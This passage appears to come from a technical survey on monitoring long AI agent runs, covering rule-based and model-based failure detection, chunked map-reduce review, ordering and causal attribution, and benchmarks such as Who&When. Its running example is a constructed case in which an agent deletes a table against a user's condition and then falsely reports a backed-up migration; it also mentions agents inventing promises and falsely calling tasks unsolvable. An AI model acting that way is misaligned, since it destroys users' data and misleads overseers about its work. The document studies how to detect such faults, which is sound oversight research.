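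The rules led to better results with fewer interventions, for example 1.5 instead of 7.4 per run with MiniMax M2.5. This suggests that rules can find useful moments for a model to examine. But the test measured whether the agent solved the task, not whether anyone understood the run better. Stronger agents may also benefit less.

The same flags would be weak evidence of failure if a report used them as warnings. Drifts occurred in 86% of unmonitored runs on SWE-bench Pro and 78% on the easier SWE-bench Verified. The agents solved about half of the issues on the easier set, so at least 28% of those runs contained a drift and still succeeded. The threshold for stagnation is seven consecutive steps, chosen because the longest phase averaged 5.64 steps in successful runs and 7.61 in unsuccessful ones. Those averages are so close that many successful runs probably cross the threshold too. An agent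 working on a database migration would need different phases and a different threshold.

### Rules written for each run

Fixed rules can't anticipate every user's instructions. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model to write constraints for each failed run. The model bases some on the tool descriptions and, where available, the company's policy, and others on the task and the steps so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. Code checks the assertion if it concerns structured fields, and a model checks it if it requires interpretation.

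In one example, a shopping assistant tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. The constraint counts the options in the tool result and finds a different number. AgentRx adds the violation to a log with the step number and the evidence. A model judge then reads the log and the trajectory and picks the root-cause step.

The benchmark has 170 failed trajectories that people labelled by hand. With GPT-5, the judge found the exact step in these percentages of cases:

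| Source of the runs | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail customer service | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| Flash, cloud incidents | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 32.6 | 34.1 |
| Nine other task domains | 51.9 | 61.5 |

The gains are large in two groups and within the normal variation between runs in the other two. A cheaper version, which writes all the constraints at once, costs $0.18 per trajectory, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

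A true violation can also lead the judge to the wrong cause. In one Magentic-One run, the agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that. The evidence highlighted a content-policy block at step 51, so the judge blamed the block. In a Flash run, a server was unreachable, but most of the violations concerned how the agent had written its query. A summarizer that gets only flagged steps would be even more prone to this kind of error, because it couldn't look for an earlier cause.

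Barke and colleagues avoid the recall limit by giving the judge the whole trajectory as well as the violations. They can do this because even the longest group averages only 16,500 tokens per run.

For the migration, a good constraint would have the guard "this step deletes the old table" and the assertion "someone has checked the backup". It would fire at step 640 and identify the missing check. But AgentRx writes its constraints from the run so far, which by that step is almost 1.3 million tokens long. A pipeline for long runs could instead write constraints whenever a user message arrives and store them until a later step meets the guard.

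### Faults that no rule names

Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four types but none of two other types. They missed runs in which the agent looked up an order again instead of reading the refund policy, because no rule specified the sequence of tool calls. They also missed promises the agent invented in its reply, because no rule checked the reply's wording.

Adding a rule afterwards only partly solved this. The rule, which required tools to be used in a set order, caught all 50 wrong lookups and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had not flagged. The scripted agent always worked in the same order, while a real agent can do a job properly in more than one way.

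Dubois and colleagues had similar trouble with refusals in cybersecurity tasks. Their search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed those worded differently. They replaced it with the model-based refusal scanner described earlier, which agreed with their own labels in 99% of 400 cases. Checking the results still revealed a kind of refusal they hadn't defined, in which the agent gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable.

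They recommend running rules and models in parallel and reading the cases where they disagree. They also suggest giving the model an "other" category so it can report things outside the list. If rules catch 80% of the relevant facts, an open-ended reading catches 60%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92%. In practice they often miss the same things. For example, a rule that checks exit codes and a model that skims 75 steps would both count the empty backup as a success. In Mohammadi's test, the model judge caught all of the wrong lookups that the rules had missed, but only 18% of the invented promises. The judge was a small model with 14 billion parameters, so a current one would probably do better.

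Reading a random sample of the unflagged steps is more useful across many runs than within one. Suppose the rules miss two of the migration's ten important steps and a reviewer reads a random 5% of the unflagged ones, about 42 steps. The chance of finding at least one of the two is just under 10%, so the sample probably won't improve this report. Over 100 similar runs, however, sampling at the same rate would turn up about ten missed steps, which the reviewer could use to estimate the recall of the rules and to write new ones. Dubois and colleagues also advise sampling where problems are more likely, such as runs that came close to a limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. This finds more faults per hour of reading, but only a random sample gives a fair estimate of how many the rules miss.

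## Errors that no single chunk shows

A cross-chunk error is one that a reader can recognize only by combining steps from different chunks. The migration's deletion is an example, because it breaks an instruction given seven chunks earlier. A random sample of steps can't reveal such an error, because no single step contains it.

Whether an error is visible within a single chunk depends partly on where the pipeline cuts the trajectory. With 75-step chunks and randomly placed boundaries, two steps that are 10 apart fall in different chunks about 13% of the time, and two that are 60 apart do so 80% of the time. Steps 75 or more apart are always in different chunks.

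Short runs largely avoid this problem. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. The decisive error had occurred by step 7 in half of the runs, and a first visible sign of failure had appeared by about step 16 in half. The runs averaged around 35 steps, so most would fit into one chunk of 75 steps.

### Four kinds

The first example below comes from the constructed migration, and the other three are variations on it.

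| Kind | Example | What one chunk shows |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction broken much later | The user sets a condition at step 110, and the agent deletes the table at step 640 without meeting it. | A condition nobody has violated, or a routine clean-up |
| Two statements that contradict each other | The agent counts 50,000 rows at step 300 and reports at step 800 that it copied all 48,000. | One plausible number |
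| A small deviation that matters only when repeated | The user allows 100 skipped rows in total, and the agent skips 15 in every chunk. | 15 skipped rows, well within the limit |
| A wrong value carried forward | The agent notes a price in dollars at step 200 that is really in cents, and uses the note at step 700. | An unremarkable note, or correct arithmetic |

The agent skipped 180 rows in total, but the correct answer to "Did the agent skip more than 100 rows?" is "no" for each of the 12 chunks. Click farms, which Anthropic's monitoring system looks for, are similar because the harm is visible only in the aggregate.

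A wrong value can persist through a lot of checking. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent recorded the price of one night's lodging as the total for two nights. Later steps checked the plan and corrected the budget for food and activities, but left the lodging total unchanged.

### Why the answer is "no" twelve times

Suppose a model has to answer "Did the agent make a serious error in this part of the run?" in each of the migration's 12 calls. Even a careful model can answer "no" every time, because each of the four steps that matter looks harmless or repairable within its own chunk, and the other eight chunks contain only routine work. A reducer that receives only those 12 "no" answers cannot detect the error.

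For the final stage to see the whole fault, the summaries would have to mention the following:

- **Chunk 2:** at step 110, the user told the agent to keep the old table until someone had checked the backup.
- **Chunk 6:** the backup at step 395 wrote zero bytes, and nobody checked or repeated it by step 450.
- **Chunks 7 and 8:** nobody checked or repeated the backup.
- **Chunk 9:** the agent deleted the old table at step 640, and nobody checked or repeated the backup before that.
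- **Chunk 12:** at step 870, the agent claimed a complete, backed-up migration.

These lines take up perhaps 150 tokens, and the 12 summaries have room for 6,000, so there is enough space for them. It is harder to identify, in each call, what will matter in other chunks, especially in chunks 7 and 8, where the relevant fact is that nothing happened.

Which lines matter also depends on the question. The agent broke the instruction by deleting the table without a check, even if the backup was perfect. The file size helps determine whether anyone can recover the data and whether the final message is true.

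### What the chunk outputs must keep

The general condition is that the final stage can decide a question only if the chunk outputs keep everything on which the answer depends. Let x₁ to xₙ be the chunks, g the call that processes each one and h the final stage. The pipeline then computes

h(g(x₁), g(x₂), …, g(xₙ)).

If two trajectories produce the same chunk outputs, h receives the same input for both and can't distinguish them. For example, a second run of the migration might be identical except that the user never set the condition. If the summary of chunk 2 is "The user and the agent discussed the new table" for both runs, a final model, however capable, can't determine that the deletion was a violation in the first run but permissible in the second.

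The chunks often need a different question from the one the reviewer wants answered. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If one chunk contains 1 and 9 and another contains 2 and 5, the answer is 2. But if each chunk returns its own second-smallest number, the final stage gets only 9 and 5 and can't recover the 2. In their system, a planning model rewrites the prompt so that each chunk returns its two smallest numbers, which is always enough to find the answer.

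How much information must pass between chunks depends on the question. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) derives the amount for three tasks, using idealized language models that each hold one part of an input. Looking up a single fact takes a constant amount of communication, however many models share the input. Tracking a state takes an amount proportional to the number of models. Following a chain of k links, in which each answer determines what to look for next, takes about k exchanges, and splitting the input doesn't make this faster.

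Whether someone has checked the backup is a state. Each chunk of the migration could return "checked", "replaced by a new, unchecked backup" or "no change", and code could combine the 12 answers in order. Tracing the wrong price means following a chain from the total at step 700 to the note at step 200, then to the source of the price. A single round of map-reduce doesn't allow for the second lookup. The proofs concern artificial tasks and worst cases, but they suggest that some errors need several passes even when every call works perfectly.

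### Three sources of loss

Xu and colleagues separate the loss due to dependence between chunks from the losses due to the combining step and to the model's own errors. Let S be the score of an answer and y* the correct answer. The best possible chunk outputs in the prescribed format are a*, and the actual ones are â. The best available way of combining them is h*, and the actual one is h. The share of the ideal score that the pipeline keeps is

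S(h(â)) / S(y*) = [S(h\*(a\*)) / S(y\*)] × [S(h(a\*)) / S(h\*(a\*))] × [S(h(â)) / S(h(a\*))].

The first factor, task noise, measures the loss from dividing the input into chunks when everything else is perfect. The second, aggregator noise, measures errors in the combining step, and the third, model noise, measures errors within the chunks. The formula is true by definition because its middle terms cancel, but it helps diagnose where a pipeline loses performance. For example, if the factors are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the pipeline keeps 36% of the ideal score. Perfect models in both stages would raise this to 50%, and going further would require dividing the input differently or producing richer outputs from each chunk.

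Nobody has the perfect outputs a*, so Xu and colleagues couldn't measure the factors directly. They inferred which one dominated from how scores changed with chunk size on six tasks of 128,000 tokens each. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Task | One call | Best score with chunks | Best chunk size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value that belongs to a key | 0.15 | 1.00 | 16,000 or 32,000 |
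| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.57 | 16,000 |
| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.63 | 16,000 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.46 | 4,000 |
| Summarize a text | 0.19 | 0.28 | 8,000 |
| Name a masked character in a dialogue | 0.18 | 0.17 | 64,000 |

Chunking helped on every task except identifying the masked character, which depends on how people talk to and about one another across the script. On that task, the score rose from 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens to 0.17 with chunks of 64,000, but never exceeded the single-call score. This is weak evidence for task noise, because even the single call got fewer than one in five right.

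On the number task, Llama with chunking also beat a single call to the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33. All these models are old, and current ones handle 128,000 tokens far better, so the length at which chunking starts to beat a single call is probably much greater now. But better models don't improve the first factor, because it applies even when the outputs are the best possible.

The study also chose chunk sizes by trying each one on only five documents, which led to the best achievable score in four of six cases. These were question-answering and summarization tasks, in which chunks depend little on one another. A developer who tunes chunk size for agent reviews this way should include runs with known cross-chunk errors, or may choose chunks that are too small.

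### Passing on evidence and confidence

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, tried to make the chunk outputs richer. Their system, mentioned earlier, is designed for both dependence and conflict between chunks, and each call returns four fields:

1. **Extracted information:** the facts relevant to the question.
2. **Rationale:** how the model gets from those facts to an answer.
3. **Answer:** the chunk's own answer, or "no information".
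4. **Confidence:** a score of up to 5.

The first two fields handle dependence between chunks by letting the final stage combine facts even when no chunk's answer is right. The confidence score is for conflicts between chunks. The prompt includes graded examples to make scores comparable. In one, the text describes an 18-year-old who can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim that he can swim gets 5 points, the claim that he will become an athlete gets 3.5, and the claim that he can play chess gets 0. If the outputs are too long for one call, an intermediate stage merges them in groups and keeps the same four fields.

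Zhou and colleagues tested the method on InfiniteBench, a set of tasks with inputs averaging over 100,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B, which has a window of only 8,000 tokens, averaged 68.7 with it, compared with 57.3 for GPT-4 in single calls. LongAgent, an earlier system that also splits the text, scored 53.8 with the same Llama model. Removing parts of the method shows where the gain came from:

| Version | English comprehension | Finding numbers | Debugging code |
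|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.2 | 91.4 | 62.9 |
| Without calibrated confidence | 39.2 | 90.0 | 58.1 |
| Without calibration or the structure | 25.9 | 56.0 | 46.5 |

Most of the benefit came from passing on facts and reasoning, and much less from calibration.

Two features of the pipeline would cause trouble in an agent review. First, it discards any chunk for which the model answers "no information". If the question is whether the agent made a serious error, the model could well give that answer for chunk 2, and the user's condition would be lost. Second, the confidence score measures how well the text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The final message in chunk 12 fully supports the claim that a backup exists, so that claim could get 5 points, as could the zero bytes in chunk 6. A reviewer's pipeline should therefore label each fact as a tool result or as something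 the agent wrote, and give the tool result priority when they conflict.

### Three ways to read a failed run

Who&When, a dataset of failed runs, allows a more direct test of how much context a model needs to find an error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected its 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these logs, 126 come from systems assembled by an algorithm and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system designed by people, and have up to 130 steps.

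Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling each failure with the agent responsible and the decisive error step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same agent and step in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the entire log and names the agent and the step.
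- **Step by step:** the model reads the log up to step 1, then up to step 2 and so on, and stops at the first step it considers wrong.
- **Binary search:** the model reads the log and decides which half contains the error, then reads only that half and chooses again until one step remains.

The next table shows how many input tokens each method needs for a log of n steps with T tokens each. C is the number of tokens in the task and instructions, and i is the step at which the step-by-step method stops. The last column leaves out C and assumes that the step-by-step method stops at the deletion.

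| Strategy | Input tokens | The migration |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | C + nT | 1.8 million |
| Step by step | i × C + T × i(i + 1)/2 | 410 million |
| Binary search | ⌈log₂ n⌉ × C + nT × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), one term per round | 3.6 million |

None of the three methods could run on the migration at present window sizes. Reading all at once and the first round of binary search would each take 1.8 million tokens in one call, and the step-by-step method would exceed a window of 1 million tokens at around step 500.

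These are the percentages of correct answers when GPT-4o didn't know the right solution to the task, which is the usual situation for a reviewer:

| Strategy | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
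| Binary search | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log clearly helped to identify the agent. The results for the exact step are much less certain. In the short logs, all three methods did worse than guessing, and the last column amounts to two, five and four correct answers. The methods ranked in mostly the same order with other models, though. The all-at-once method also did best, at 43.1%, when an answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct. That may be close enough for a reviewer who will open the log anyway.

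Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and all three methods scored close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. More recent results on LongRCA Bench, which has longer runs, are similarly low, at 7.6%, 5.3% and 3.4% for the three methods in the same order.

Current models do much better on the original dataset. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, repeated two of the methods with Claude Opus 5. The all-at-once method found the exact step in 46.4% of the generated teams' logs and 22.4% of Magentic-One's. The step-by-step method found it in 42.4% and 25.9%, respectively.

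Such scores still need a baseline. On the customer-service failures in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time.

#### How choosing a half discards evidence

Binary search works well on a sorted list because one comparison proves that the answer isn't in the other half. A model that searches a log this way has no such proof, and even if it chooses the half with the error, the evidence that it is an error may be in the half it discarded.

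In the migration, the first choice is between steps 1–450 and steps 451–900. The condition and the empty backup are in the first half, and the deletion and the false claim are in the second. If a model with a large enough window reads everything and correctly chooses the second half, in the next round it sees the deletion without the condition, and has no better reason to suspect step 640 than the model had in the call for chunk 9. If it chooses the first half, it can find the empty file but never sees the agent delete the table. The pseudocode that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published is more restrictive, because it shows the model only the first half of the current range before each choice.

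A pipeline could reduce the damage by carrying a short list of facts from the discarded half into the next round. That list would have to meet the same condition as any chunk output.

The step-by-step method keeps everything up to the current step, so the condition is available when the model reaches the deletion. But it can't account for whether the agent later repairs a mistake, and one false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless steps, with independent errors, it has only a 4% chance of reaching step 640.

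### Overlap, standing instructions and a second pass

Overlapping the chunks helps with any of the four kinds of error only if the relevant steps are close together. Xu and colleagues overlapped Llama's chunks by 1,000 tokens. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, the score for open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and the score for summaries rose from 0.24 to 0.25. The score for the masked-character task, where chunks depend on each other most, stayed at 0.07.

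Including the task and all standing instructions with every chunk is meant to help the model reading it notice when the agent breaks an instruction. Some failures, such as endless retries, are visible in the agent's behaviour, but others can be recognized only by comparing that behaviour with what the user asked for. Zhao and colleagues designed a test around this distinction, in which a monitoring model gets either the task's name alone or the name and the core requirements. A model that reads chunk 9 without the user's condition is like the monitor that gets only the name.

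If the task and the user's messages come to 3,000 tokens, 12 copies add 36,000 tokens, or 2% of the migration. A parser can collect the task and messages without a model, since logs normally mark who wrote each message. Each instruction should keep its step number so the model doesn't apply it to steps the agent took before receiving it. The parser would miss rules the agent came across elsewhere, such as in a project's documentation.

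With the condition in its prompt, the call for chunk 9 can flag the deletion as a possible violation, but it can't tell from that chunk whether someone checked the backup earlier. The prompt should let the call return an open question, such as "Did anyone check the backup before step 640?" A second pass can then search for the answer in chunks 6, 7 and 8, with one call per chunk. These three calls read 450,000 tokens in total, a quarter of the run, and could answer the question.

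A second pass is also the best of the three remedies for contradictions and for wrong values carried forward, because the first pass shows what to look for. If two summaries give different row counts, a model can reopen both steps. If a total looks suspicious, it can trace the number back through the steps that used it. Bakish and colleagues built a graph that links later steps to the earlier outputs they inherited. In the 125 logs from generated teams, Opus 5 found the exact step where the error occurred 46.4% of the time with the raw log and 52.0% with the graph in a single call. A more flexible version, which let it follow the links and check them against the log, reached 55.2%, or 11 more correct answers than with the raw log.

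The second pass has to look at new evidence. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 failed runs with a median record of 286,000 tokens, which the judging model could search with tools. Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 score of 0.471 after its first diagnosis. Three more turns raised this to 0.479 when the model was told only to reconsider, and to 0.608 when it was told to search for evidence it hadn't read. With GPT-5.5, both approaches raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so an explicit instruction to search isn't always necessary. On short logs, where the judge had already read nearly everything, it often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one when given more turns.

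None of the three remedies reliably catches small deviations that add up. A second pass starts from something suspicious, and 15 skipped rows in one chunk don't look suspicious. The output for each chunk has to include the number of skipped rows, even when it is within the limit, and code has to add up these counts before the total is compared with 100.

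## What happens to order and cause

Adding up the skipped rows works because a sum is the same whatever order the chunks come in. But this also means a sum can't show what happened first, which is why a plain total didn't help with the alternating-sign task. The reducers "any", mean and union have the same limit, since reordering the chunk outputs doesn't change their results.

### Two runs with the same events

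Suppose the migration's backup at step 395 had written a complete file, and the agent later checked the file by restoring it to a spare database. The two versions below differ only in when the agent ran the check.

| Step | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | The user tells the agent to keep the old table until someone has checked the backup. | The same |
| 395 | The agent writes a complete backup. | The same |
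| 560 | The agent checks the backup successfully. | The agent deletes the old table. |
| 640 | The agent deletes the old table. | The agent checks the backup successfully. |
| Verdict | It followed the instruction. | It broke the instruction. |

The union of events gives the same list for both versions: an instruction, a backup, a successful check and a deletion. The check comes before the deletion in half of the 24 possible orders, so the list alone doesn't show which came first. A reducer that keeps only the last known state does depend on order, but it can't distinguish the two runs either, because both end with the old table gone and a good backup in place. Yet in version B the agent worked for 80 steps without knowing whether anyone could recover the data.

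Prose has the same weakness. "The agent verified the backup and removed the old table" would pass as a summary of either run. The order of sentences is only a hint, since a model that merges summaries may collect everything about backups in one paragraph. Chunk numbers would settle this case, because steps 560 and 640 fall in chunks 8 and 9, but they wouldn't help if the two steps were 610 and 640. Step numbers settle both cases for a few tokens per event, and code can then test whether

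b < c < d,

where d is the deletion, b is the last step before it that wrote the backup, and c is a successful check. It matters that b is the last such step. If the agent checked the backup at step 450 and overwrote it at step 600, nobody has checked the file that exists at step 640. A summary that gives only the first occurrence of each event would hide this.

### Agents that work at the same time

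Step numbers have a clear meaning as long as one agent does all the work. With parallel sub-agents, there may be no single true order to report. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, dealt with this problem for computers that communicate by messages. He defined a relation "happened before", written a → b, by three rules:

1. If a and b belong to the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
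2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

If event a happened before event b, written a → b, then a could have affected b. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, so neither could have affected the other.

Each agent in a run can count as a process, and the task it receives and the result it returns are messages. A file that one agent writes and another reads also works much like a message, so Transect's record of shared-file accesses would supply some of the links between agents.

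Suppose the main agent starts two sub-agents in one step, one to check the backup and one to delete the old table, and later collects both results. The check and the deletion both happen after the start and before the collection, but no message connects them, so they are concurrent. A log could list either one first and be equally consistent with the recorded messages. Lamport showed that one can always extend the partial order to a complete one, but that the result depends on the clocks and tie-breaking rule chosen. The step numbers in a log that interleaves several agents depend on a similar choice.

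Timestamps help if the clocks agree closely enough, but they may not when sub-agents run on different machines. Even reliable timestamps can mislead. If the check finished two seconds before the deletion, the agents technically met the user's condition, though the sub-agent that deleted the table had no way of knowing the result. A report should therefore state that the two steps ran in parallel with no recorded exchange between them, and leave open the possibility that the log missed one.

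### When a later step changes an earlier one

Even when the steps are in the correct order, a later step can change the meaning of an earlier one. In the original migration, the deletion at step 640 turns the empty backup from a repairable defect into a possible data loss, but by then a pipeline that reads chunks in order has already finished the summary of chunk 6. Conversely, if the agent had noticed the empty file at step 500 and repeated the backup, the summary of chunk 6 would still report a failed backup, and the final report might list a failure that did no harm.

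A later call can correct a running summary, but only if the summary still includes the earlier event. In map-reduce, each map call can at least limit its claims to what had happened by the end of its chunk. "The backup was empty, and nobody had repaired it by step 450" remains true whatever happens later, whereas "the backup failed" may not. The reducer can then look for a repair in the summaries of later chunks.

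Some evidence that later steps matter comes from StepFinder, a small neural network that Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, trained to find the root-cause step. A language model converts each step into a list of numbers, and the network reads the sequence forwards and backwards and scores every step. It also has a built-in preference for early steps. For training, the researchers had a language model write over 4,000 failed runs with known errors. They tested the network on the failed runs in Who&When and then removed or changed parts of it. These are the percentages of runs in which each version found the exact step:

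| Version | Generated teams, 126 runs | Magentic-One, 58 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 29.6 | 23.0 |
| Without the preference for early steps | 27.0 | 20.1 |
| Reads forwards only | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| Without the module that reads the sequence | 25.1 | 12.6 |

On the longer Magentic-One runs, the network that couldn't look ahead found about five errors, while the full network found about 13. That fits the idea that a step's role often becomes clear only later. But the results differ by only a handful of runs, and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each subset. Removing the module also makes the network smaller, so order may not account for the whole drop. And the forward-only version did worse on Magentic-One than the version without the module, which is hard to explain if reading in order helps. Scrambling the steps while leaving the network intact would have tested the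 effect of order more cleanly.

### Three claims that sound alike

Summaries often omit the order of steps and include unsupported causal claims. A report can connect two steps in three ways, each of which needs different evidence.

| Statement | What it claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent deleted the table 245 steps after the backup." | Succession in time | Two step numbers |
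| "The check at step 560 read the file from step 395." | Recorded dependence | The same file, unchanged, in both steps |
| "The agent deleted the table because the backup had reported success." | Cause | Evidence that the agent would otherwise have kept the table |

The order of steps rules out few possible causes of the deletion. All 639 earlier steps "happened before" it in Lamport's sense, so any of them could have affected it. Recorded dependencies rule out more steps, but they can include files the agent opened and never used.

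The third statement is about what would have happened in a different run, which a log can't show directly. The agent may have written its reason just before the deletion. That reason is worth quoting, although a model's stated reason isn't always its real one. A stronger test is to rerun the agent from shortly before the deletion with the success message changed to a failure. This would take several attempts because agents behave differently from run to run, and few reviewers will have a copy of the environment.

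A summarizer can easily write "because" without evidence of a cause, and the word makes a report read better. Chang and colleagues counted missing reasons as errors in their book summaries, which is fair for a novel. For an agent run, however, a prompt that asks for a coherent account may encourage the model to supply reasons that nobody recorded. The prompt could tell the model to write "after" when one event followed another, "used" when one step is recorded as depending on another, and "because" only with a source link to a stated reason or a test.

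### Graphs of what depended on what

Several systems try to recover the dependencies before a model explains anything. The most cautious is AgentTrails, a prototype by Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*. It turns a log into a graph with two kinds of nodes, tool calls and the things they use or produce, such as files and returned values. The graph has three kinds of links:

- **Exact links:** code links an output to a later call if the call's arguments contain the output's identifier, path, filename or web address.
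- **Candidates:** the system notes weaker matches, such as a shared value or column name, but doesn't treat them as established.
- **Edits by a model:** a language model can propose changes to the graph, and code accepts only those that refer to existing nodes and respect the order of steps.

The graph keeps the three kinds of link distinct, so a reviewer can see which rest on a literal match and which a model inferred. In a physics calculation, it showed several independent constants feeding into one intermediate value, which the agent then used to calculate two energy shifts. These steps can be far apart in the raw log. The accuracy of the links is still unknown. Wu and colleagues have labelled 234 true dependencies in ten logs but haven't published scores, and they haven't assessed the method on very long runs.

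Exact links have two gaps that matter for the migration. If the agent writes two backups to the same path, the published matching rule fits both, so a check could appear to depend on the wrong one. More seriously, a command that deletes a table contains the table's name but nothing about the backup. Neither version therefore has an exact link from the check to the deletion, even though in Version A the agent waited for the check, which influenced its decision through its context. A reviewer still needs the step numbers to tell the versions apart.

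CHIEF, described by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, relies on a language model for almost all of its graph. It works on failed runs by several agents:

1. The model divides the run into subtasks, guided by worked solutions to similar tasks, and extracts what each agent observed, thought, did and produced.
2. It links subtasks and agents by describing how a fault in one could lead to an anomaly in the next. It links steps by matching the output of one to the input of another.
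3. It writes acceptance criteria for every subtask and works backwards from the end, looking for subtasks, then agents, then steps that don't meet them.
4. For each suspect step, it asks whether the error started there or came from an earlier step. It clears errors that a later step corrected, which is a direct use of hindsight.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first gives a model the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, and has it describe what a sound run should look like. The model doesn't see the steps yet, so the agents' reasoning can't mislead it. It then summarizes the run in separate windows and picks out suspicious steps. For pairs of these steps, it records whether the later one builds on the earlier one, repeats it, ignores it, corrects it or introduces a new error. A sixth label marks an earlier step as a dead end, meaning that nothing later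 uses its output. Finally, the model estimates whether correcting a given step would have saved the run, without rerunning the agents.

Both teams tested their systems on Who&When. The figures are percentages of runs with the exact step correct.

| System | Generated teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, given the right answer to the task | 52.0 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF, without the answer | 45.6 | 29.3 |
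| CHIEF with DeepSeek V3.2, as rerun by Rafi and colleagues | 30.0 | 10.3 |
| FALAT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0 | 29.1 |
| FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0 | 25.9 |

The rerun's results differ greatly from CHIEF's own figures, although both used DeepSeek V3.2. Different settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers, may explain some of the gap, but the gap makes any ranking of the two systems doubtful. Newer models have also caught up on the short runs from generated teams. Claude Opus 5 did about as well by reading the raw logs in one call, so an elaborate graph built with an older model brings little or no advantage on these runs.

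Tests that remove parts of each system give a better idea of what the graphs contribute. On the Magentic-One runs, a model given the raw log identified the right step in 5.2% of cases and the right agent in 50.0%. With CHIEF's graph but without the guided search, it identified the right step in 19.0% but the right agent in only 37.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that so much structure is too much for a model that has no procedure for using it. The complete system scored 29.3% for steps and 77.6% for agents. In FALAT, leaving out the labels for pairs of steps lowered the score by 4.7 points on the generated teams and by 3.4 points, or about two of the 58 runs, on Magentic-One.

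A long run would be difficult for both. CHIEF's published prompts include the whole log, so in its present form it can't handle the migration's 1.8 million tokens. Wang and colleagues warn that the model can also invent links. FALAT processes the log one window at a time, which Rafi and colleagues say may miss dependencies that span windows. Its expectations come from the original task, so they wouldn't include a condition that the user adds at step 110. The label for dead ends is risky too, because backups normally go unused. Nothing reads the empty file after step 395, so the system could discard the step that matters unless the model detects that the final message depends on it.

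### What the log has to contain

CHIEF and FALAT can work from little more than each step's text and the agent's name, but then a model has to infer most of the links. Identifying the links exactly requires better records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, recommends logging typed events instead of free text alone. These events include user requests, tool calls and their outputs, memory reads and writes, and messages between agents.

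Three additions would be particularly useful for the questions in this section. A fingerprint of each file's contents at every read and write would distinguish the first backup from the second. Identifiers for the step that started each sub-agent and the step that received its result would let code determine which events were concurrent. A copy of the agent's context after each compaction would show whether the user's condition was still there at step 640. If it wasn't, the agent may have lost the instruction rather than ignored it, which calls for a different remedy.

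### Directions the agent didn't take

A dependency graph records what the agent did but usually leaves out the options it considered and dropped, which can explain a result just as well. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents for work lasting from minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One found out only by accident that an experiment had used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000.

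The team then built Atlas, a workspace that displays a run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and every node is one turn of the agent. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and the reasons it recorded. Links connect papers, hypotheses and experiments to the turns that produced them. A separate mode steps through the turns in order.

The tree depends on the agent to record its own choices. In some phases, the agent's instructions require it to list two or three deferred options and any it has ruled out. The runs in the study averaged 22 deferred and six ruled-out options. Some of these may be alternatives that the agent wrote down because it had to, and a choice it made without noticing won't appear.

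In the study, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on questions from their own work, one with Atlas and one with a chat window and a document viewer. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for how well they could follow the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without. For making sense of the outputs, the medians were 6.0 and 4.0. Thirteen of the 14 reported a lower workload with Atlas, though three found it easier to stay oriented in the simpler workspace. The chat log contained the same pursued, deferred and ruled-out directions as the tree, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the tree arranges them.

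All of these outcomes are self-reported. Nobody tested whether participants understood the runs correctly or found more errors, and ratings can differ from results, as they did for the Diplomacy hypotheses. The runs reviewed with Atlas also contained about a fifth fewer papers, experiments and other outputs on average, which may have made them a little easier to review.

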